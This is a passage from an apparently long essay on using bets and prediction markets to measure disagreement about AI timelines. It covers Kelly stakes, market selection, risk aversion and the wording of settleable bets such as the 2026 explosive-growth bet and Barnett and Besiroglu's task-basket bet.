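where w is the starting share, L is the total log loss of the market prices and Lᵢ is the bettor's own. Nobody can own more than all the money, so the final share is at most 1, and therefore

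L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/w).

This holds for every bettor and any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. When Ana and Ben start with equal wealth, the total log loss of the prices can exceed that of the better forecaster by at most ln 2, or 0.69. When Ana starts with 5% of their combined wealth, the limit is 0.05 if Ben is the better forecaster and 3.00 if Ana is.

A total of 3.00 would be small over a hundred bets, but it is large over three. If the first three milestones all come out "yes", Ana's log loss is 2.08 and the prices' log loss is 4.93. The difference of 2.85 is nearly all of the 3.00 that the theorem allows. The prices would do well from then on, but three successive AI milestones could take a decade or more.

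The paper's simulation shows the process working under good conditions. One hundred Kelly bettors each started with 1% of the wealth and a fixed probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. They bet 150 times on an event whose true probability was 50%, and the price stayed very close to the frequency with which the event had occurred so far. The event happened in ten of the first 15 rounds, after which wealth was concentrated around bettors whose probability was near two-thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who started with no opinion and saw the same results. Since the bettors never changed their probabilities, the price moved only because money changed hands. A market on AI timelines would not have equal starting shares or 150 repetitions.

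### Whether the accurate end up with the money

In the traditional account of what economists call market selection, traders who forecast better than average accumulate wealth, so their forecasts gain influence on prices, and prices approach true values (Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Later research found that this happens only under certain conditions.

Whether accurate bettors end up richest depends partly on how they bet. Blume and Easley had earlier shown that, among traders who save at the same rate, those who maximise expected log wealth eventually own everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, points out that if nobody follows this rule, the most prosperous traders need not be the most accurate. If Ana were exactly right that each milestone has a 50% chance but staked all her money every time, she would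 have a 1 in 32 chance of having any left after five bets.

Sandroni found a more favourable result for traders who plan their saving and investment over an unlimited future. If all of them are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs keep any wealth in the long run. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to complete markets in general, meaning markets where people can trade on every possible outcome. Willingness to take risks doesn't affect who keeps their wealth. Suppose Ana and Ben can trade on an endless series of milestones. Ana is certain that half of them will come out "yes" in the long run, and Ben is certain that a tenth will. Each sells all claims to wealth in the futures the other expects, because each thinks those futures are impossible. If one of them is right, only that person has any wealth left.

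A patient person with worse beliefs can outlast an impatient one with better beliefs. The exact conditions for survival are also delicate. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems about which traders must lose everything.

Blume and Easley showed that market selection can fail when markets are incomplete. If some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset, they can push its price so high that better-informed people prefer to spend their money now, and so save too little to keep their share of the wealth. Markets on AI timelines are very incomplete, since nobody offers contracts on every date and every state of the economy that might follow.

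In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues studied a setting closer to Ana and Ben's, in which people with fixed beliefs consider one bet at a time. They proved that when everyone stakes the full Kelly amount, all the money goes to the person whose belief is closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, and the price converges to that belief. That price can be a poor forecast. In one of their examples, one bettor believes the probability is 30%, another believes it is 80%, and the true probability is 60%. The second bettor ends up with all the money, and the price settles at 80%.

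The same thing could happen to Ana and Ben. If the true probability for each milestone were 30%, their simple average would be exactly right. But full Kelly betting would eventually transfer all the money to Ana, because her belief is slightly closer by relative entropy, and the price would move to her 50%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes how a market that selects the single most accurate person loses the accuracy it could gain when people's opposite errors cancel.

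Kets and colleagues found in simulations that the errors do cancel if everyone stakes only a tiny fraction of the Kelly amount. Bettors on both sides of the truth then keep some wealth, and the average price appeared to match the true probability. In *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) showed that this match is exact only as the stakes shrink toward zero. With larger stakes, the average price can be further from the truth, in percentage points, than one of the bettors is. In their example, the true probability is 20%, the bettors believe 10% and 32%, and the price averages 31.9%. They also showed that if both bettors keep some wealth, the average price is always closer to the truth than either bettor's belief when distance is measured by relative entropy.

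Bottazzi and Giachini also considered a bettor who starts with the right probability but then adopts the latest market price as their belief. The price converges to the other bettor's opinion. AI forecasters who revise their timelines toward a market price could make that price less accurate in the same way, because their bets would no longer reflect what they know.

Selection can also be very slow. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) reran a simulation by Kets and colleagues in which three bettors estimate an event's probability at 30%, 50% and 80%, the true probability is 60%, and each bettor stakes 1% of the Kelly amount. With the original settings, which discarded the first 90,000 rounds, the bettors appeared to keep 9%, 52% and 39% of the wealth. Their long-run shares are 0%, 67% and 33%, but wealth took more than four million rounds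 to settle at those levels.

Ana catches up with Ben's wealth much faster with full Kelly stakes. She needs about six milestones on average if the true probability is 50%, and about 41 if it is 30%. If the milestones run one after another and each takes four years, even the faster case takes more than two decades.

### What the price reveals about beliefs

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, argued that a market price need not equal the average probability that traders give to an event, although people often read it that way. In his model, traders care only about their expected winnings and have limited budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader bets their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced, so the price equals the fraction of traders whose probability for the event is above the price.

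At a price of 30 cents, 30% of the traders think the event is more than 30% likely. The average belief of all the traders could be as low as 9%, if this group thinks the chance is only just above 30% and the rest are certain the event will not happen. It could be as high as 51%, if this group is certain the event will happen and the rest think the chance is just under 30%. Manski's example is a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents in October 2002, which in this model is compatible with any average belief between about 56% and 94%.

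If Ana and Ben bet like this with $10,000 each, the price would be 50 cents, matching the probability Ana assigns. If Ben had 19 times Ana's wealth, it would be 10 cents, matching his. With Kelly stakes, the price was 30 cents when they were equally wealthy and 12 cents when Ben was richer. The same two opinions can therefore produce four different prices, depending on the bettors' wealth and caution.

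Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that, in a broad class of models, prices are usually close to the average belief. In the final version of his paper, Manski (2005) accepted that the price equals the average belief weighted by budget when traders maximise the expected logarithm of their money. For AI timelines, the weighting is the bigger problem. It hardly matters in a market with thousands of traders whose wealth is unrelated to their forecasts, but it matters a great deal in a small group. In a 2026 bet on economic growth, for example, one person put up $200,000 of one side's $240,000.

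*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave a different reply, that nobody had promised the price would be an average of beliefs. Supporters of these markets claim that the price is a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best, and Manski did not offer a better one. This is a fair defence of markets on elections, where people can compare many past prices with results, but markets on distant AI milestones have no such record yet. People trying to settle an argument also need to know how far apart the two sides are, and Manski showed that in his model the price gives no information about that. A price of 30 cents could come from traders who nearly all agree or from two opposing camps who are each almost certain. He suggested asking people for their probabilities directly and paying them by a proper scoring rule.

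### Reducing the influence of wealth

One reason to leave the weights alone comes from *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014), which argues that people with more to invest have a stronger incentive to inform themselves, so they tend to forecast better, and their larger trades improve the price. A $2,000 study of AI progress would cost Ana a fifth of her wealth and Ben about 1% of his. But this argument works only if the richer bettor does the research, and Ben might not bother for an expected profit of $720.

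One remedy is to give everyone the same budget, which makes the wealth-weighted price a plain average of beliefs. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, examined how well such a market chooses between two answers when each person has a private clue of known reliability. With Kelly bettors, the answer with the higher price would also win a vote weighted by how far each person's accuracy exceeds 50%.

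In one example, two people with reliabilities of 90% and 60% favour answer A, while three with reliabilities of 70%, 60% and 60% favour B. A simple majority picks B. The Kelly price of A is 52 cents, so the market picks A, which is also the best choice given everyone's reliability. If the same people bet to maximise expected winnings, the price of A would be 40 cents and the market would pick B. A Kelly market with equal budgets therefore still gives more influence to confident people, whether or not their confidence is justified.

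Equal budgets work best when people start with them and then keep their winnings. If the organisers reset the budgets after every bet, people with good records gain no extra influence, and Ana and Ben's price stays at 30 cents however many milestones AI reaches. If the true probability is 50%, the price would score worse than Ana's forecast by an average of 0.087 per bet. After eight bets, the expected total gap would exceed 0.69, which is the limit in a market where winnings accumulate.

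A cap on stakes is easier to enforce, because nobody has to disclose their wealth. If no one may stake more than $6,667, Ben reaches the limit and Ana does not, and the price goes back to 30 cents. The cap raises Ben's expected profit from $720 to $1,905 but cuts Ana's from $13,674 to $1,905. She loses most of her reward for holding an unpopular view that may be right, and therefore much of her incentive to investigate the question. However, both of them have less to lose. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) argues more broadly for restricting trade between people whose beliefs differ, for the sake of the traders' own welfare.

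Play money removes the effect of outside wealth, because everyone starts with the same number of points and later differences come only from their bets. Giving everyone equal weight can produce good forecasts. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online contest called ProbabilitySports in which the unweighted average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. But points can't pay for research, and a sceptic who loses a bet loses only points.

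Any remedy that makes betting less attractive could also drive people away. Brown and Yang's *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* compared betting on the Queen's Club tennis tournament in years when it did and did not clash with a major football tournament. Prices were significantly less informative in the years when football drew bettors away.

Ana and Ben could avoid the pricing problem by paying each other the difference in their logarithmic scores, since the amounts would depend on their beliefs and an agreed scale but not on their wealth. But at $1,000 per unit of score, Ben expects to make $368, which is only 0.2% of his $190,000, so he would need another reason to bet, such as wanting to be publicly right about AI. A scale large enough to interest him would be dangerous for Ana. At $10,000 per unit, she would owe him $5,878 if AI missed the date, which is more than half her wealth.

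## Adjusting the stakes for risk aversion

At a price of 30 cents, the Kelly stakes were 29% of Ana's wealth and 67% of Ben's, more than most people would risk. Economists measure this caution with a number called relative risk aversion, or R.

### What R measures

An extra dollar usually matters less to people the richer they are, and R measures how quickly its value falls as wealth grows. If the utility U(W) is the value someone places on having wealth W, then R = −W·U″(W)/U′(W). When R is the same at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/W^R, so doubling someone's wealth halves that value if R = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if R = 2. A person with R = 0 values every dollar equally and cares only about average winnings.

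A Kelly bettor has R = 1 and would risk losing up to half their wealth for an even chance of doubling it. Someone with R = 2 would risk no more than a third.

### How expected growth depends on R

Ana can buy a dollar of wealth in the "yes" outcome for 30 cents and a dollar in the "no" outcome for 70 cents. Let Y and N be what each dollar she owns becomes after a "yes" and after a "no". She can afford any pair for which mY + (1 − m)N = 1. At the best pair, the last cent she spends on either outcome has the same value to her, so

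p / (m·Y^R) = (1 − p) / ((1 − m)·N^R).

Y and N are therefore proportional to (p/m)^(1/R) and ((1 − p)/(1 − m))^(1/R). With R = 1, these are the Kelly multipliers, 1.667 and 0.714. With R = 2, Ana takes their square roots, 1.291 and 0.845. That pair costs 97.9 cents per dollar of her wealth, so she can scale both numbers up by 2.2%, to 1.319 and 0.863. Her stake is then $1,366, or about 14% of her wealth.

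Ana's expected log-growth is the average of the logarithms of Y and N, weighted by her probabilities. Soklakov writes it as

(1/R)·D₁(p||m) + ((R − 1)/R)·Dₐ(p||m), where a = 1/R.

D₁ is the relative entropy, which is what a Kelly bettor expects. Taking the root divides the logarithms of the Kelly multipliers by R, which produces the first term. The second term comes from the scaling up. It contains the Rényi divergence of order a, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities:

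Dₐ(p||m) = ln( p^a·m^(1−a) + (1 − p)^a·(1 − m)^(1−a) ) / (a − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches the relative entropy, D₁, as a approaches 1. It never decreases as a rises, so expected growth can't exceed the Kelly bettor's, whether R is above or below 1. For Ana, with R = 2, D₁ is 0.087 and the Rényi divergence of order ½ is 0.043. Her expected growth is the average of the two, 0.065.

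The Rényi divergence also measures how good the best bet is for the gambler. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019) found this in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* by working out the best bets on a single race for every level of risk aversion. In *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries*, Ducuara, Haapasalo and Takakura (2026) showed that the guaranteed wealth someone would accept in place of the bet is their current wealth multiplied by the exponential of the divergence. For Ana with R = 2, the bet is worth as much as a guaranteed 4.4% gain in wealth.

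The following table keeps the price at 30 cents and varies R:

| R | Ana's stake | Ana's expected log-growth | Guaranteed gain Ana would accept instead | Ben's stake | Ben's expected log-growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.000 | 19.0% | 91% | 0.058 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.087 | 9.1% | 67% | 0.116 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.065 | 4.4% | 40% | 0.092 |
| 2.5 | 11% | 0.055 | 3.4% | 33% | 0.080 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.031 | 1.7% | 18% | 0.047 |

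Soklakov reports growth, which can overstate how much the bet is worth to a cautious person. Log-growth of 0.065 corresponds to a gain of 6.7%, but Ana, with R = 2, would give up the bet for a certain gain of 4.4%. To compare the bet with a safe investment, as Soklakov suggests, she should use the 4.4%.

### How risk averse investors are

Bob, the scientist who bets against Maggie in Soklakov's example, has an expected growth of 6.9% a round if his R is 1 and 4.8% if it is 2.5. Over 100 rounds, his money would grow 986-fold at the higher rate and 120-fold at the lower. Soklakov concludes that Bob would see a large disagreement at any realistic level of caution. Over the same range of R, Ana's expected growth falls by 37%, from 0.087 to 0.055, so two people with identical beliefs but different R can measure the same disagreement quite differently.

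The range from 1 to 2.5 comes from stock market data. In *One trade at a time*, Soklakov (2015) used published monthly estimates of how much more investors expected to earn from the S&P 500 than from safe assets, from September 2008 to April 2015. He inferred the market's probabilities for future share prices from option prices. For each value of R, he then worked out what an investor must believe to hold shares at market prices, and what return that investor would expect. For each month, he picked the R whose expected return matched that month's estimate.

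He also gives a simpler version, in which the expected extra return is (R − ½) times the square of the market's volatility. With a typical volatility of 20% a year, an R of 1 implies an extra 2% a year and an R of 2.5 implies 8%. When he used the returns investors received between 2000 and 2015, the range for R widened to 0.5 to 3. He considers that range too wide, because the calculation treats investors as if they had foreseen those returns.

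These figures are a reasonable starting point for a bet on AI, but they describe people who own shares in hundreds of companies. Soklakov warns that his equation describes a single investment strategy and fails to describe a whole person. Someone relaxed about a pension fund may be much more cautious about a bet that could cost them a third of their savings in one day.

### Fractional Kelly bets

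A fractional Kelly bet is a fixed share of the Kelly stake. With a share of one half, Ana would risk 14.3% of her wealth and Ben 33.3%. Ana's expected growth would be 0.067 and Ben's 0.080, more than half of what each would expect from the full Kelly stake.

Smaller stakes also protect people whose forecasts are wrong. With full Kelly stakes, both bettors' average log-growth is negative if the true probability is between 18.6% and 39.7%. Half stakes narrow this range to 24.8%–34.9%. If the true probability is 30%, Ana's average log-growth improves from −0.082 to −0.022 and Ben's from −0.154 to −0.028.

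Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a fractional Kelly bet is the same as a full Kelly bet by someone with a less extreme belief. If λ is the fraction, then

λ(p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m.

Ana's half stake is therefore the full stake of someone who thinks the probability is 40%, midway between her 50% and the market price. She might have a good reason to adopt the 40% figure herself. Beygelzimer and colleagues justify setting λ to t/(t + t′) when a bettor's belief rests on t observations and she thinks the market's rests on t′, so λ is one half when the two numbers are equal. An observer who sees only Ana's stake cannot tell whether she thinks the probability is 50% but dislikes risk, or thinks it is only 40%.

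In a market of such bettors, each person influences the price as if their wealth were λ times as large. The price becomes

m = (λ₁w₁p₁ + … + λₙwₙpₙ) / (λ₁w₁ + … + λₙwₙ),

an average weighted by both wealth and confidence. If Ana and Ben have $10,000 each, Ana bets half the Kelly stake and Ben bets all of it, the price falls from 30 to 23.3 cents. Caution can also offset wealth. When Ben had $190,000, the price was 12 cents, but it would return to 30 if he staked only one-nineteenth of the Kelly amount.

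Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 bettors with everyone staking a fifth of the Kelly amount. Wealth stayed more evenly spread than before, and the price kept fluctuating. The price behaved like an average of past results in which each result counts 4% less with every round. Money therefore moves more slowly to the better forecasters when everyone bets cautiously.

Half Kelly is only a rough substitute for R = 2. In lecture notes also titled *The Kelly Criterion*, the economist Karl Whelan calls it an "urban legend" that higher risk aversion justifies betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake. The exact stakes for R = 2 are 13.7% for Ana and 40.3% for Ben, or 48% and 60% of their Kelly stakes. The two rules agree exactly for investments with lognormal returns, a common approximation for shares, but not for a bet that pays everything or nothing.

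### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing against the idea that everyone should bet the Kelly amount. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011, a reprint from 1979), he concedes that over enough bets a Kelly bettor will almost certainly finish ahead of him, but replies that he is acting to suit his "own tastes for risk". In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011, also a reprint), he rejects the belief that the Kelly rule must come close to maximising anyone's expected utility if the sequence of bets is long enough.

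If Ana's R is 2 and she stakes the full Kelly amount, the bet multiplies her wealth by 1.667 or 0.714 with equal probability. She values that gamble the same as keeping her present wealth, so the bet is worth nothing to her. The same is true for anyone with R = 2 who bets the full Kelly amount, whatever their belief and whatever the price. Repeating the bet a hundred times would not help, because each repetition would also be worth nothing to her.

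Ziemba (2016) accepts these points in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, but denies that they count against using the rule with care. He ran 1,000 simulations of a gambler who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 cents per dollar staked. Full Kelly betting turned the $1,000 into more than $100,000 in 166 runs, with a median of $17,269 across all runs, but one run ended with $18. Half Kelly betting passed $100,000 only once and had a median of $8,043, but its worst result was $145, and it made a profit in 954 runs, compared with 870 for full Kelly.

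Soklakov instead accepts that people do not all maximise log wealth, and adds a second term to his formula to account for their risk aversion, R. This answers Samuelson's objection as it applies to measurement. But the size of a disagreement then depends on R as well as on the two forecasts, and nobody can observe R directly.

The forum post *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* defends the Kelly rule for people who don't know their utility function. They may still know that they want to keep betting without going broke, and the rule lets them do that. The argument makes sense for a professional gambler, but it depends on having many more bets to come.

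### One bet instead of many

Ana can make her bet on the milestone only once. With R = 2, her expected log-growth is 0.065, but the logarithm of her wealth will either rise by 0.277 or fall by 0.147.

Even a series of bets on milestones would be too short for full Kelly to reliably beat half Kelly. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run in which the Kelly rule wins can be "quite long" for risky investments such as business ventures. If Ana's 50% is correct and the price stays at 30 cents, she needs roughly 270 independent bets before full Kelly has a 95% chance of beating half Kelly, which would take more than a thousand years at one milestone every four years.

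However, the long-run argument was only a reason for choosing R = 1. Once Ana knows her own R, she can calculate her best stake for a single bet, because the derivation above doesn't assume that bets are repeated. Ziemba cites results by Samuelson and Jan Mossin showing that someone with constant R stakes the same fraction of their wealth in every round of a series of identical, independent bets. So Ana should risk 14% of her wealth whether this is her only bet or the first of a hundred.

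In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that these choices are inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, such a person would refuse the last one. That makes the 99th effectively the last, so they would refuse it too, and so on back to the first. Since repetition doesn't make a bad bet good for such a person, they have no reason to refuse a good bet on AI just because it won't be repeated.

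In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) consider a gambler who starts a single bet with a target return, rather than a utility function, and looks for the strategy most likely to reach it. A higher target means a lower chance of success, and Rényi divergences describe the trade-off. The best strategies are the same ones that maximise expected utility for people with constant R. For R = 2, Ana would divide her whole $10,000 between the two outcomes in proportion to the square root of the product of her probability and the price, putting $3,956 on "yes" and $6,044 on "no". This gives her the same final wealth as staking $1,366 on "yes" contracts.

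Unlike a Kelly bettor, she has to know the price before she can divide her money. Arcos and colleagues also derive Soklakov's growth formula.

Ana's four-range timeline from earlier illustrates the trade-off between the size of a return and the chance of getting it. If she bet everything on the milestone arriving by the end of 2028, she would have a 35% chance of multiplying her money by five. Betting everything on arrival by the end of 2032 would give her a 65% chance of multiplying it by 2.35, and betting everything on arrival by the end of 2040 would give her an 85% chance of multiplying it by 1.48.

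In all three cases she loses everything if she is wrong, so the chance of reaching a target is a poor guide by itself. Samuelson similarly criticized the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. People following that rule would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million.

Arcos and colleagues therefore answer only part of the objection. They show that Rényi divergences and R still describe the choices when there are few bets, although some steps use approximations that are accurate only for many bets. Their work cannot make Ana's result less dependent on luck.

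Sharing the bet can reduce the risk to each person. Samuelson points out that an insurance company does not become safer by insuring more ships unless it also divides the risk among more owners. Ana could split her Kelly stake of $2,857 with nine friends who share her forecast and have $10,000 each. Each of the ten would then risk $286, which is no more than someone with an R of 9 would choose to stake, and Ben would still face the same total bet.

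### What happens to the price and the sides

Ana and Ben may also differ in how risk averse they are. If each has $10,000, their wealth and beliefs stay the same, and they trade at the price where their chosen stakes match, the results are:

| Ana's R | Ben's R | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30.0 cents |
| 2 | 2 | 27.6 cents |
| 2 | 1 | 22.5 cents |
| 1 | 2 | 34.8 cents |

The price moves toward the forecast of the less risk-averse bettor. It also changes when both have R = 2, because Ben, who is nearly certain, cuts his stake by a smaller proportion than Ana does. A price of 22.5 cents therefore reflects Ana's risk aversion as well as the two forecasts.

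But Ana buys and Ben sells in every row. The ratio of Ana's wealth after a "yes" to her wealth after a "no" equals the odds she gives the event divided by the odds implied by the price, all raised to a power that depends on R. Whatever the value of R, this ratio is above 1 whenever her probability is above the price. So in this model, risk aversion alone can shrink her bet almost to nothing but cannot make her bet on the other side.

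The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam defined a coward as someone who will not bet when offered two-to-one odds and a choice of sides. Samuelson corrected him by adding that the bet must be small enough. When the stakes are that small, each extra dollar has almost the same value to the bettor, so anyone who maximises expected utility should accept a favourable bet. Samuelson allows one exception, for people whose utility has a sharp corner at their present wealth, so that even a tiny loss hurts much more than an equal gain pleases.

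Two experts who refuse a large bet on AI timelines may still agree to a small one. The sides they take will show who assigns the milestone a higher probability, provided that neither expects money to be worth less if the milestone arrives.

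## Wording a milestone that can be settled

Ana and Ben have so far bet on "some milestone", which is enough to work out stakes but not to decide who gets paid. Real bettors need wording that lets them decide, years later, whether AI did what one of them expected. They have to choose what to measure, who measures it, the deadline, how to treat close calls, what happens if the measure disappears and who arbitrates. Five people who made a bet in August 2026 dealt with all of these choices in a short public document.

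### The 2026 growth bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet on whether AI will make the US economy grow explosively. The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 that it will, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll bet $40,000 that it won't, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000. The totals are $60,000 and $240,000, so the odds are 4:1 and the implied probability of explosive growth is 20%. MacAskill's bet is with Moll, while Albanie and Cohen each have a separate bet with Ho, so nobody has to cover anyone else's debt.

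The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. In a steadily growing economy, that peak is the figure from exactly a year earlier, so the fast-growth side needs 15% growth in a year. The current rate is about 2%.

Measuring growth from the previous peak matters after a recession. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 90 and recovers to 104 a year later. That is growth of 15.6% in a year, but the rebound doesn't count because 104 is only 4% above the old peak. The clause also makes the test harder to meet if a real AI boom follows a slump. Starting from 90, GDP per person would have to grow by 28% in a year to reach 115, which is 15% above the old peak.

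Another clause says that only human beings count as people. If official statistics included AI systems in the population, GDP per person could fall even as AI made the country richer. Adding AIs equal to a tenth of the human population would turn a 15% rise in GDP per person into a 4.5% rise. The rebound clause comes from a post by Moll and the humans-only clause from a post by MacAskill, and each was meant to prevent its author from losing the bet unfairly.

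The bettors used figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that publishes US GDP, and specified the exact table and series. The BEA would publish these figures anyway, and none of the bettors can influence them. Company accounts are less reliable. Abramovitch, who bet against an AI market crash in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, attributed most of his 4% chance of losing to accidents such as fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies whose revenue decided the bet. Most of his risk was therefore of losing even though the market hadn't crashed.

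The fast-growth side wins as soon as the BEA reports a qualifying quarter, which could happen in 2030. The other side can't win until the BEA publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034. A boom of exactly 15% a year would have to begin by the end of 2032 to count, but if the economy were doubling every year, a single quarter of growth would be enough.

The bet needs a rule for close results because the BEA revises its estimates. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors rely on the agency's third estimate for that quarter. Outside this range, they don't wait for the third estimate. A first estimate of 15.6% would win the bet for the fast-growth side even if the next estimate were 14.8%, because later revisions do not reopen a settled bet. The bettors accepted a small risk of paying the wrong side so that the bet would end definitively.

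If the BEA abandons the series, or the result is unclear for some other reason, a neutral arbiter will decide. The bettors plan to name the arbiter later. Choosing now would be easier, because once a dispute has begun each side will know which candidates are likely to favour it. The document has no procedure for choosing one if they can't agree.

The remaining clauses deal with payment. All amounts are in August 2026 dollars and rise with the consumer price index, so if prices rose by 25%, MacAskill would owe Moll $12,500 instead of $10,000. This protects the winner's purchasing power but adds no interest. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety and governance or on existential risk. Even in this carefully written agreement, one phrase is ambiguous: the "he" in "a charity he chooses" could refer to either MacAskill or Moll, though they could probably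 settle that quickly.

No third party holds the stakes in escrow. The bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation", according to the document. More than seven years after making the bet, Ho could owe $200,000, and the terms don't cover what happens if someone dies or goes bankrupt.

The bet may have grown since August. Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which summarises a post by the economist Arnold Kling. Dwarkesh Patel has joined the fast-growth side, and the economist Robin Hanson supports the other side.

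### Which timelines the growth bet tests

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the dispute "genuine and important" and sides with Moll. The dispute is at least as much about economics as about AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that AI capabilities are already exploding and will continue to do so, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

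They argue that explosive growth requires several conditions to hold at once. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, including research, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. Firms would also have to invest in producing the extra output and find buyers for it, without AI-driven cyberattacks destroying too much of the value. GDP may also miss some of the benefits people get from AI. Moll could therefore win his bet even if AI arrives as early as MacAskill expects.

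An older debate in Asterisk, *The Great Inflection?*, separates the two issues. Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. As a rough guide, the chance of winning the growth bet is the chance that AI automates most work in time, multiplied by the chance that explosive growth follows. A bettor who accepts Besiroglu's 65% would need to give automation a 31% chance of arriving in time for 20% to be a fair price. At the top of Clancy's range, that price would be fair only if automation were certain to arrive in time. Their figures for the bet's 15% growth threshold might be somewhat higher, because their example of explosive growth was 20% a year.

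Two people can take opposite sides of this bet while sharing the same AI timeline. Suppose both give automation a 50% chance of arriving in time, but one accepts Besiroglu's 65% chance of explosive growth if it does, and the other puts that chance at 15%. Their probabilities for the bet are then 32.5% and 7.5%. Both would trade at 20%, and the result would mainly test their economic views.

Some researchers think the two issues are closely connected. Potlogea and Ho (Anson Ho, not the bettor) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth surges more easily than they expected in a model they helped build at the research group Epoch AI. For someone who accepts that model, the bet is a fairly good test of whether AI will automate a large part of the economy by the early 2030s.

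The threshold also excludes some very fast growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, a forecast that Moll and Imas cite as an example of what they doubt. If the economy grew by 12% every year from 2030, Amodei would be right, but the fast-growth side would still lose the bet, just as it would if growth were 2%.

The growth bet doesn't settle Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement about whether there will be an intelligence explosion before 2029. AI could surpass every human expert in 2028 while regulation, construction and ordinary business habits keep growth at 5% until 2034. Or it could do so in 2031 and set off a boom in 2033, and the fast-growth side would win even though Kokotajlo's forecast was too early. The bet also can't test a forecast of AI in 2050, since that forecast implies slow growth until 2033.

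GDP may also miss danger from AI. In *Updating my AI timelines*, the researcher Matthew Barnett wrote that AI could be "highly competent, general, and dangerous" well before it could raise world growth above 30%. In his own growth bet with Ted Sanders, which runs until 2043, he added energy use as a second measure. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* reports that Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Energy use might reflect a huge expansion of computing that GDP figures missed, but both measures would still miss AI that was dangerous without using much more energy.

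### A basket of precise tasks

Bettors can measure AI's abilities more directly by listing tasks. Barnett and Besiroglu did this in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), a response to a post that gave a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven tasks and offered to bet, at even odds, that AI would complete at most one of them by 1 January 2026. They also offered a version ending in 2030, in which they would stake a third as much as their opponents.

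After losing confidence in the bet, Barnett went through the tasks again:

| Task | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, so 80% would not show great competence |
| One training run using 10^30 operations or $1 billion of computing | The existing trend would pass this easily |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
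| Over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a coding test, on the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | He still thought this one was right |
| Tesla cars making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime |

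The rules were very detailed. For example, the bettors would price a training run at the cheapest rate from three cloud companies, adjusted for inflation and the falling cost of computing. The detail helped when a reader suggested that Britain's plan for a £900 million supercomputer might satisfy the condition, because Barnett could reply that the rule concerned the cost of a single training run, not of the machine.

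Detailed rules could not make up for a poor choice of tasks. Barnett had relied on descriptions of MATH as a difficult dataset. He looked through it only after Google's Minerva model scored above 50%, less than three months after the offer, and found problems that an ordinary online calculator could solve. The earlier record of 6.9% had made the task look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, which was a small model even then.

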